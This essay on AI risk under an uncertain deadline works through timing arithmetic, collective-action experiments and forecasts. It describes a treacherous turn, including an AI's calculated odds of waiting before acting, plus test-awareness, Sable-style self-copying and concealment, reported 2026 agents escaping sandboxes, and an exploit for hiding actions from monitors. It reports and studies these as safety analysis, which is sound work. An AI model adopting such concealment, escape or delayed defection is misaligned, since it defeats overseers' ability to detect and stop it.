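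## Acting when the deadline is unknown

Characters in a countdown film know when the disaster will come, so they can delay for a while without harm. A government would not know when a worse AI incident was coming, even if it had taken every incident of 2026 seriously.

### Why a known date makes waiting safe

Suppose it takes one year to respond to a danger by passing a law and building the safeguards the law requires. This number and the others in the next few pages are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for AI.

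If everyone knows that the harm will come in exactly two years, and the work needed takes one year, people can wait a year and still finish just in time. They could spend that year finding out what works.

Now suppose that the harm is equally likely to strike at every moment, with an even chance that it comes within two years. The probability that it comes within t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718 and λ is the rate at which the harm strikes. An even chance within two years makes λ about 0.35 per year. The formula then gives a 29 percent chance of harm within one year and 50 percent within two. Someone who starts now needs one year without disaster and fails in 29 percent of cases. Someone who starts a year from now needs two such years and fails in half. Early on, each month of delay adds about two percentage points to the chance of failure.

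The danger from AI probably changes as the systems improve, so a constant rate is a crude assumption. But if there is an even chance of harm within two years, any plan that finishes two years from now fails half the time, whatever happens in between. How the danger changes over time only affects how well people do if they start now. If the danger starts near zero and grows steadily, with the same even chance of harm within two years, a one-year plan started now fails in only 16 percent of cases. Someone who believes the danger is still small, but accepts the two-year estimate, therefore loses more by waiting than they would if the danger were constant.

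A quiet year is also less reassuring than it feels. If the rate of disaster is constant, the second year is exactly as dangerous as the first, just as WOPR would get no closer to the launch code by guessing at random. People do not know the rate, so they can learn something from a year without disaster. Suppose they think it equally likely that the chance of disaster reaches 50 percent after two years or after twenty. After one quiet year, the probability of the two-year case falls only from 50 percent to 42 percent.

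### Waiting for a warning

A common plan is to wait until something goes clearly wrong and then act. Even if people recognise the warning at once, this works only if the lead time, which is the time between the warning and the harm, is longer than the response time.

Suppose that a warning comes in 80 percent of cases, and that lead times average 12 months and follow an exponential distribution. Short lead times are then common, with half under about eight months, and a few are very long. When a warning comes, the chance that it comes more than 12 months ahead is e^(−12/12), or 37 percent. The overall chance of getting more than 12 months' warning is 80 percent of that, or 29 percent. The table shows the result when one of these numbers changes.

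| Chance of a warning | Average lead time | Response time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 months | 12 months | 29% |
| 100% | 12 months | 12 months | 37% |
| 80% | 24 months | 12 months | 49% |
| 80% | 12 months | 5 months | 53% |
| 80% | 12 months | 24 months | 11% |

An alarm that never misses a danger adds less than eight points. Cutting the response time from twelve months to five adds more than twenty, and people can do that without knowing anything more about the danger. If drafting and debating the rules takes seven of the twelve months, they can do that before any warning comes, leaving only five months of work for afterwards.

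Governments may well need longer than a year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. The last row of the table is closer to that pace, and in that case the plan fails about nine times in ten.

The table leaves out false alarms. Including them would favour responses that take less time and effort, because a government that spent a year on every false alarm would soon stop responding to warnings.

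### The case for waiting

So far the arithmetic assumes that people know what to do and that doing it has no drawbacks. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review of research for policymakers, calls the problem with this assumption the "evidence dilemma". AI improves faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

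Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He says the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any significant degree, so studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks extra time is worth having now because current models offer almost endless insight into what goes wrong.

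Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He runs one of the companies that a pause would have stopped, but his question about the extra time is still fair.

We can calculate when better information justifies a delay. In the first example, the response takes a year and there is an even chance of disaster within two years. Suppose there are also two possible safeguards, only one of which works, and a year of research would show which. If an early choice is final, waiting is better. People who wait for the research always choose correctly but start a year late, so they succeed half the time. People who pick a safeguard now are right half the time and succeed in only about 35 percent of cases.

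Suppose instead that people who picked the wrong safeguard can drop it after a year and start on the other. They then succeed in about 60 percent of cases, which is better than waiting. The dilemma is therefore most serious for measures that are hard to undo, such as a treaty or a large new agency with a fixed method. It matters much less for reversible measures, or for work that helps whichever safeguard turns out to be right, like training inspectors. Some of that work did not need the models of 2026, and governments would be able to respond faster now if it had started earlier.

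### How groups handle an uncertain limit

One person can do this arithmetic and act on it, but when a danger threatens everybody, many people or governments have to pay for a remedy together, and uncertainty can stop them even when they all want it.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could spend up to €11 on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15 from a separate fund.

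When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight groups out of ten bought enough. In the other versions, a computerised wheel picked the number after everyone had paid, and the average was still 150. When the range was 145 to 155, four groups out of ten bought enough to be safe whatever the wheel picked, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. When the range was 140 to 160, no group escaped.

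This sharp change follows from what one more chip is worth to the student who buys it. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns 5 cents, for a net cost of 95 cents. If the number of chips needed could be anything in a range 20 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one in twenty. With €15 to lose, the student saves 75 cents on average by buying it, so a selfish student keeps the money. In a range of ten chips, the same chip saves €1.50 on average and is worth buying. The choice changes at a range about 15.8 chips wide (15 ÷ 0.95). For the whole group, the chip is worth buying in both versions, because it protects ten people.

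When the threshold was uncertain, the students' purchases fell short, and most students also broke their pledges. With a known threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 18 percent did.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that people still cooperate when they are unsure how bad the disaster would be, but that cooperation breaks down when they don't know where the threshold lies. If AI policy works the same way, disagreement about whether a catastrophe would kill thousands or billions harms cooperation less than disagreement about which system would cause it.

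In both studies the students knew when the game would end and were unsure only of the amount. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) tested uncertainty about when the game would end. Groups of six had to collect 120 units of play money, and each player could give 0, 2 or 4 units per round from a starting fund of 40. If the group fell short, its members had a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they had kept. Some groups knew that they had ten rounds. For others, a throw of virtual dice could end the game after any round from the eighth onward or, in the most uncertain version, from the sixth onward. The game lasted ten rounds on average in every version.

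Players who did not know the deadline gave more in the early rounds, while groups with a known deadline gave less after round five and made up for it in round ten. This is the opposite of the complacency one might expect without a deadline. It fits an older computer model in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, in which simulated players with a fixed number of rounds put off contributing for as long as they could.

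Yet the early start did not bring more success. More than 65 percent of groups with a known deadline reached the target. Groups with slight uncertainty did about as well, and those with the most uncertainty did worse. They could have reached the target safely, because six players giving the maximum would have collected 120 units in five rounds, before the game could end, and each would have given the same 20 units as in a slower plan. But a player who gives the maximum at the start has to trust that five strangers are doing the same. The drop may also be partly due to chance, since one version had only 12 groups and the other 15, and the researchers' computer model showed no significant difference in success.

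A warning halfway through may help if it is precise. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a similar ten-round game with 240 people. When players knew that they needed $120, 90 percent of groups collected it. When the amount could be anything from zero to $240, 30 percent of groups reached $120. Two further sets of groups started with that wide range and received an unexpected warning in round six. Among groups told that the amount was between $84 and $156, 40 percent reached $120. Among those given a narrower range, $108 to $132, 70 percent did, though with ten groups in each version this improvement was not statistically significant.

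That warning also came early enough, because the players could still have given $120 in the remaining rounds. The players in all of these games were also sure that there was a threshold, because the experimenters had told them so. Governments negotiating over AI don't agree that one exists. Hurlstone and colleagues do note an encouraging result from earlier work, that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

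### Where the dates for AI come from

Several prominent people have put numbers on the time left, but the numbers measure different things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. That is the length of the delay he wants, whether those levels are two years away or ten. Elsewhere in the essay he comes closer to giving a date. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He bases this on that attack and on how fast models are improving, and does not present it as a calculation.

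In January he had forecast that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. Fortune (2026) noted that he has been largely right about when certain capabilities would arrive, but not always about their effects.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, briefed members of Congress in September and told them they had about a year, or slightly longer, to put safeguards in place. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), he said researchers used to expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in 30 to 50 years, and many now expect it within a few. His deadline for Congress is therefore based on other people's forecasts of the technology. If superintelligence were three years away and a law took two years to pass and enforce, Congress would have one year to start.

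Forecasts vary widely. In its July 2026 list of questions on AGI, Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The dates are four years apart because the two questions use different definitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among experts, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Its definition is much stricter and requires the AI to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

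All of these are forecasts of when an ability will arrive, and harm could come well before or after it, or never. Still, disagreement about dates is not a reason to wait, though it is sometimes offered as one. Suppose again that a government gives equal weight to two forecasts, one putting the even-chance point two years away and the other twenty, and that its response takes a year. If it starts now, the ability arrives before the response is ready in about 16 percent of cases. If it starts a year from now, that rises to about 28 percent. Most of the extra risk comes from the near date, so giving the far date half the weight because many respectable experts favour it only about halves the risk added by waiting.

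Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for limits on the computing power that companies may use. His argument does not depend on knowing the year AGI will arrive. In March 2025, he cited forecasters who gave a 25 percent chance of AGI, by some definition, within one to two years and 50 percent for two to five years.

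### Clocks that do not measure time

The Swiss business school IMD publishes the *AI Safety Clock*, which looks like the clocks in the films. It shows how close the world is to "midnight", when AI systems operate outside human control and could do great harm. Researchers set it by judging how sophisticated and autonomous AI has become and how far it can act in the physical world and in critical systems.

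In September 2025, IMD (2025) moved its AI Safety Clock forward four minutes to 20 minutes before midnight, bringing the total for the clock's first year to nine minutes. In March 2026, IMD (2026) moved it forward another two minutes, citing AI agents in everyday use and in weapons. The clock was still at 18 minutes before midnight that September, after the attack on Hugging Face.

These minutes can't be converted into months. At the pace of the clock's first year, midnight would arrive around the end of 2027, but at the pace of the following six months, it would arrive in the autumn of 2030. Neither date means anything, because the researchers move the hand when their opinion changes, and they can move it back. An earlier version of the page for IMD's *AI Safety Clock* called the reading "a symbolic measure". Readers who know this can use the clock as a summary of expert concern, but someone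 who sees only "18 minutes to midnight" may infer a rate that the clock doesn't provide.

Declared limits have a longer history in climate policy. In 2009, governments meeting in Copenhagen agreed to keep warming below 2°C, citing "the scientific view". Hurlstone and colleagues object that there is no scientific view that danger begins at 2°C. Scientists agree that dangerous thresholds exist but disagree about where they are. Only a year later, negotiators were discussing 1.5°C instead.

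Scott Barrett, who ran the experiments with poker chips, told Climate Central that each country has an incentive to do too little unless uncertainty about the threshold is close to zero, and that it never will be. So when a government declares a limit, other governments don't behave like the students who knew they needed 150 chips. Because they know the number is a convention, they act as though the range of possible thresholds were still wide.

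A date can also mislead when damage is gradual. In 2018 the UN's climate panel reported that holding warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030. Newspapers and campaigners turned this into "twelve years to save the planet", though nothing in particular happens to the climate in 2030. Damage grows with each fraction of a degree, so earlier cuts help more, and cuts made after 2030 will still help. People who believe the slogan may relax in the early years, like the groups that slackened after round five, and give up when the date has passed.

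People could make both mistakes about Hinton's year. If nothing terrible has happened by September 2027, many people will say that he was wrong, although he was talking about the time left to pass laws. That time could run out without any visible sign, as it does at 12:57 in Hitchcock's scene, when the people at the table can no longer all get out. Hinton could also simply be wrong, and nobody would be able to prove that in September 2027 either.

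### Driving in fog

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström prefers an image without a countdown. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) describes a car travelling at 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see. Häggström, who wants the driver to stop, first described Amodei's proposal as slowing to about 50 km/h, but corrected the figure to 85 when Amodei put numbers on his plan in November.

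Häggström's picture of a driver in fog contains the same comparison as the table of warnings. On a dry road, a driver needs roughly 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 65 metres from 85 km/h and 30 metres from 50 km/h. If he can see 50 metres ahead, slowing to 85 km/h is not enough to save him, but slowing to 50 km/h is. If he can see only one metre ahead, he goes over the edge at any of these speeds, though later at the lower ones. Whether Amodei's plan is reasonable therefore depends on how much it slows companies down and how much warning a dangerous AI system would give. In Häggström's picture, the fog leaves almost no warning.

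In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each record-setting model before using it for research on more capable AI.

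Häggström supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its own AI, and that no progress happens during the 14-day waits. The waits would then add 84 days. In the first example above, if every possible date came 84 days later, the failure rate of an immediate start would fall from 29 percent to about 23 percent.

Amodei also proposes legislation that would impose waits of 60 to 90 days on every leading company. Over six generations, these would total 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two he asked for in September. But Anthropic will not adopt the longer waits on its own, and Häggström thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate. With three generations, even 90-day waits would total only nine months, while the response in the example takes a year.

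## Whether people would still have time and means to stop an AI system

Machines in countdown films do a lot to help the people trying to stop them. WOPR, Colossus and the Entity all tell somebody what they are going to do, and WOPR and the Entity work slowly enough for people to calculate how much time is left.

A real AI system would have no reason to give people a countdown. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that hides its aims until nobody can stop it. Others, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, worry that society might hand over control in small steps, none of which looks like a crisis. In either case, people might never get a chance to intervene.

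### A system that waits

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explained why he expected a treacherous turn. Suppose engineers run a new AI on an isolated computer and release it only if it behaves well. An AI with harmful aims would also pass this test if it understood its situation, because bad behaviour would lead the engineers to retrain it or switch it off, while release would give it more computing power and more contact with the world. It would therefore cooperate until people could no longer retrain it or switch it off.

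The value of a test depends on how often a harmful system reveals its aims during testing. Suppose that half of all new systems have harmful aims, and that a harmful one reveals them in 1 percent of tests. After 100 clean tests, the chance that a system is harmful falls from 50 percent to about 27 percent. But if harmful systems can recognise tests and so never reveal their aims, the chance is still 50 percent after a million clean tests. According to the International AI Safety Report, researchers have already found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

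An AI system that plans to act against people gains from waiting only if it expects to get stronger. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of success today and a 95 percent chance in two years, with a 10 percent risk that people discover its aims before then. Waiting gives it about an 86 percent chance. But companies replace their models often. If the model has only a 5 percent chance of still being in use in two years, waiting gives it about a 4 percent chance, slightly worse than trying now. Frequent replacement might therefore lead to early, clumsy attempts that people would notice. However, Bostrom noted that a system may accept being replaced if it expects its successors to share its aims.

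He also pointed out that the turn does not require deceit. An AI whose goal is to make its owner happy may start by doing good work, because it has no other way to achieve that goal. Once it is capable enough, it may find that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the owner's brain work better. Its earlier behaviour was sincere, so a test for dishonesty would have found nothing.

Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Bostrom thought that small accidents might teach people the wrong lesson. He imagined years in which driverless vehicles crash and military drones kill the wrong people because the software is not smart enough. The public concludes that smarter AI is safer. This is true of every system up to that point, and it encourages people to build a smarter system that is not safe.

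Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can look up an AI system's goals, because companies grow these systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the output improves, instead of designing them. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Sweet food gave human ancestors energy, so evolution favoured those who liked it, but people now also buy sucralose, which provides almost none. An AI might likewise end up with goals that nobody chose. If it became far more capable than people, it would seek the planet's energy and materials for those goals and win any conflict over them. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers get only one attempt, because they can practise only on systems too weak to defeat humanity, and their methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough.

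Critics mostly attack the middle of this argument. They say an AI with odd goals might still leave room for people, and that several rival systems might restrain each other. The premise about a single attempt matters most to whether people would have time to act. If it is true, experience with weaker systems helps only as far as the stronger one resembles them, and a system that has begun to deceive its makers differs from the weaker ones in a way its makers need to know about.

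The book includes a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company. Sable hides its reasoning, copies itself onto computers outside the company, and acquires money and human helpers, many of whom do not know who they are working for. Later it releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. Desperate for treatments, people hand AI more and more computing power, and eventually it no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know the route a real system would take. They compare this to chess against a very strong program, where a beginner can predict the result but not the moves.

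Sable wins slowly. For a long time, people could stop it by switching off the right computers, but they do not know that there is anything to switch off. By the time they recognise the danger, it is too late to intervene.

In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that a system with bad values would probably show them before it became good enough at lying to conceal them. He called this a sordid stumble. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit his account better than Bostrom's, because they acted while OpenAI could still switch them off. But even a hundred such failures would be weak evidence that every system with bad values is bad at hiding them.

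### Giving up control a step at a time

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) first describes a disaster without a villain. Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, which is not quite what they want. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to make people feel well informed than to inform them. At first, improving the measures also gives people more of what they want, and everyone gets richer. Later, companies meet their profit targets by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and citizens cannot tell which advice to trust because persuasion has improved too. Many people notice that something is wrong, but any attempt to fix it has to get past millions of systems that are each very good at protecting some target.

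In the second half of the post, some systems seek influence because doing so helped them score well in training. They behave well as long as that helps them gain influence. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack, when several automated systems fail together and people discover that they cannot manage without them. Such a crisis would begin at an identifiable time, but people would have lost the means to deal with it years earlier.

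In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if AI systems never seek power. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies, as some states live on oil. It could also break up a protest without relying on police officers who might refuse. Citizens could still vote, but striking, resigning or disobeying would no longer have any effect. In *WarGames*, the missile crews who do not turn their keys are a safeguard that depends on people being able to refuse.

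One objection to this argument is that states needed their people's labour for most of history and still treated most of them badly, so the need for workers cannot be the only thing that keeps governments decent. Another is that if AI systems really did what their users asked, users could ask them to watch for this danger and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that individuals with honest assistants can still lose to firms and states with better ones.

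In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls these dangers decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs. Together they weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived, and investigators would probably blame the shock rather than the earlier harms.

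In a hypothetical example of the slow version, a country has 10,000 officials who decide pension and benefit claims. The ministry buys an AI system that drafts the decisions, and the officials approve them. They change so few drafts that the ministry lets the number of officials shrink by a fifth each year and spends the savings on hospitals. Payments arrive sooner and complaints fall.

The country's colleges can train 1,000 new officials a year, so a government that wanted people to make the decisions again could add 4,000 in a four-year term. The number of officials falls from 10,000 to 8,000 after one year, 6,400 after two and 5,120 after three. Some time in the third year, with no other event to mark the day, it drops below 6,000. From then on, no government can bring the number back to 10,000 within one term.

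After ten years about 1,070 officials remain, and replacing the rest would take nine years. Most of them have only ever approved drafts. Claimants now use AI to write their appeals, so there is more work than the original 10,000 officials could have handled. The courts and the tax office have made the same change for the same reasons. A party that promised to restore human control would have to tell pensioners that their payments would be late for years.

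In the second year, a minister could have prevented this cheaply by ruling that the number of officials must never fall below 6,000. But she had no particular reason to do so that year, and by the next year it would have cost more.

### Why gradual progress might leave time

Christiano had argued a year earlier, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), that AI would arrive gradually. He expected that before anyone built a system that could transform the world in one leap, somebody would build a slightly worse one, and people would already be using it to make money and do research. He forecast that world output would double within a four-year period before it doubled within a single year.

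In Christiano's slow case, the world economy doubles in four years, which means growth of about 19 percent a year. It now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Governments have never had to manage a world economy growing at 19 percent. Still, people would see the change happening. Weaker systems would cause smaller failures first, and engineers could study those failures.

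Those who expect a sudden leap in AI ability often point to human evolution. A few million years of small changes separate human brains from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have reached the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build rockets, so it appeared suddenly as a side effect, whereas companies try to make AI useful at every stage, which should leave fewer easy gains to find late. His reply is reasonable, but companies aim at skills they can sell, and an ability nobody was trying to build could still arrive as abruptly as ours did.

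*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything over decades. Factory owners were slow to benefit from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and governments to be slow to adopt AI too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to correct what goes wrong.

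In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the treacherous turn less weight than Bostrom does. They argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to destroy the world would first have failed at many smaller jobs, and no sensible organisation would have given it more responsibility. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. To control AI systems, they propose methods used in other industries, such as circuit breakers that halt a runaway process and rules that give each program only the access it needs.

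Christiano wrote both the argument for gradual progress and the account of gradual failure. The two are consistent, because slow change helps only if people can still correct mistakes along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that they can. Kulveit and colleagues think that the means of correction, including votes, strikes and trained officials, weaken over time. In the invented country, the first few years go as the optimists expect.

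The argument from slow adoption also leaves out AI that no outside organisation has adopted. It covers AI in hospitals and banks, whose managers are cautious, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were taking a test inside OpenAI.

### What companies stopped in 2026

That summer and autumn, companies did stop some of their AI work, whereas Colossus's builders could not stop their system after the first day. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations of its models and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

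OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training got onto the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second pause in three months. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face incident had not been enough. Within days the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within what its users authorised.

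The September incident gives an unusually exact measurement of response time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* recounts that a monitoring system sent an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it on Slack within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but somebody had to stop it by hand. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) gives the delay in its title, about fifty times as long as the reviewer took to acknowledge the alert. This agent spent the time putting simple questions to another company's chatbot, but an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 900 actions in 2.5 hours.

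In this case the alarm worked and the switch failed, whereas in the films the alarm comes late and the switch works if the hero can reach it. The switch is at least the easier of the two to repair. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that safety improves this way in any industry, since a circuit breaker failed while the stakes were low and engineers learned that it needed fixing.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It had cut off internet access and improved its shutdown systems. It never resumed the run that had escaped.

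On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei stresses that no incident prompted the delay. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, this one came before the model existed, so nothing had yet gone wrong with it.

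Six weeks is not long at the current speed of development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, which had examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks in every half-year, it would make as much progress in the other twenty weeks as it made in forty weeks at the old speed. Smaller-scale research is in fact continuing and will make up part of the lost time, according to a note in Amodei's essay cited in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

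Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the delay. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks refining the result anyway. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, makes the same complaint, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the real start. But it does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

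### Stopping a system that resists

In all these halts, engineers ended programs on computers that their own company controlled, or decided not to start them. In September, a faulty automatic stop and slow human responses caused the delay, and press accounts mention no attempt by the agent to keep itself running. The halts are therefore good evidence that a company can stop a system that does not resist, but they provide very little evidence about Sable.

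During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses. Its developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February without realising that it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. OpenAI repaired the flaws and reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is more reassuring about careless agents than about determined ones.

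The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately examined OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. If an agent had used it in September, the reviewer on Slack would have had nothing to acknowledge. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

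An off switch also works only on the copies its owner holds. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, could run it anywhere, and Anthropic gave the security of its weights as a main reason for the six-week delay. It now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and, by its own count, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Companies usually describe such measures as protection against thieves, but they would work equally well against a model that tried to copy itself, which is the first thing Sable does once it is free.

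### Whether everyone would choose to stop

A company that can stop may still prefer to continue. Amodei wrote in November that he believes Anthropic can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor why anyone should expect Anthropic to notice if it stopped being true. If the treacherous turn is possible, noticing would be hard, because the model would behave well and the company would have sincere reasons to continue.

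Competition has the same effect. Another of StanislavKrym's commenters, RogerDearnaley, illustrates this with rough numbers. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI first and only a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. Anthropic would then make the world less safe by dropping out alone. But every company that thinks itself the most careful can reach the same conclusion. If stopping together would raise the chance to 90 percent, they would all prefer that, but no company can bring it about alone.

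OpenAI's leaders say much the same. They paused in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company could pass each limit only by showing it had adequate safeguards, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

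This would create something like the missing alarm, because companies would set the stopping points before they reached them. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Stopping may cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 percent on the day it announced the delay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day whatever the news, so the rise is evidence of little except that investors did not panic.

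Governments could solve the problem that companies cannot solve alone, but the American government has so far declined to. When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, Trump described the warnings as exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He sees AI mainly as a contest with China. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that serious legislation was unlikely before a major incident, in effect predicting that the country will wait for a warning.

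By December the president still preferred voluntary safeguards, but the public does not seem to share his confidence. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) cites a September survey in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten said keeping human control over it was an important task for government. The balance of power in Washington is about to shift, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes growing calls there for new restrictions. Lawmakers have also proposed requiring kill switches. These would help with a failure like September's, but not in the invented country, where the switch works but using it would leave the pensioners unpaid.

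Some people who work closely with AI are not sure that humans should keep control of it. Lotz reports that a number of Anthropic employees now expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems, safely and by choice. Amodei has rejected the idea. Altman and Brockman worry that humans could lose control without choosing to, and argue that this could happen even with a perfectly aligned system, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

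## Whether countdown stories change what people believe and do

In September 2026 most American adults thought that AI was developing too quickly. There had just been a summer of AI incidents, and many of these adults had also grown up with *WarGames* and the *Terminator* films, so the films may not explain their concern. Films might make people worry about AI, or teach them to expect a warning and a last chance to act. That expectation might in turn change what governments do.

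Evidence for the first of these gives little information about the others. Worry and the expectation of a last chance could even have opposite effects, since a worried person wants safeguards now, while a person who counts on a last chance feels able to wait for it.

### Films and worry

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closest to testing whether AI films worry people, in their 2018 paper *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* They asked Americans which films with armed AI they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. People who had seen more of these films were more opposed to the weapons. As an experiment, they also reminded some people of the films before asking about the weapons, which strengthened the link.

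The survey randomized who got the reminder, but not who had seen the films. People who already dislike the idea of killer robots may enjoy films in which the robots are the villains, and the survey cannot separate that from an effect of the films.

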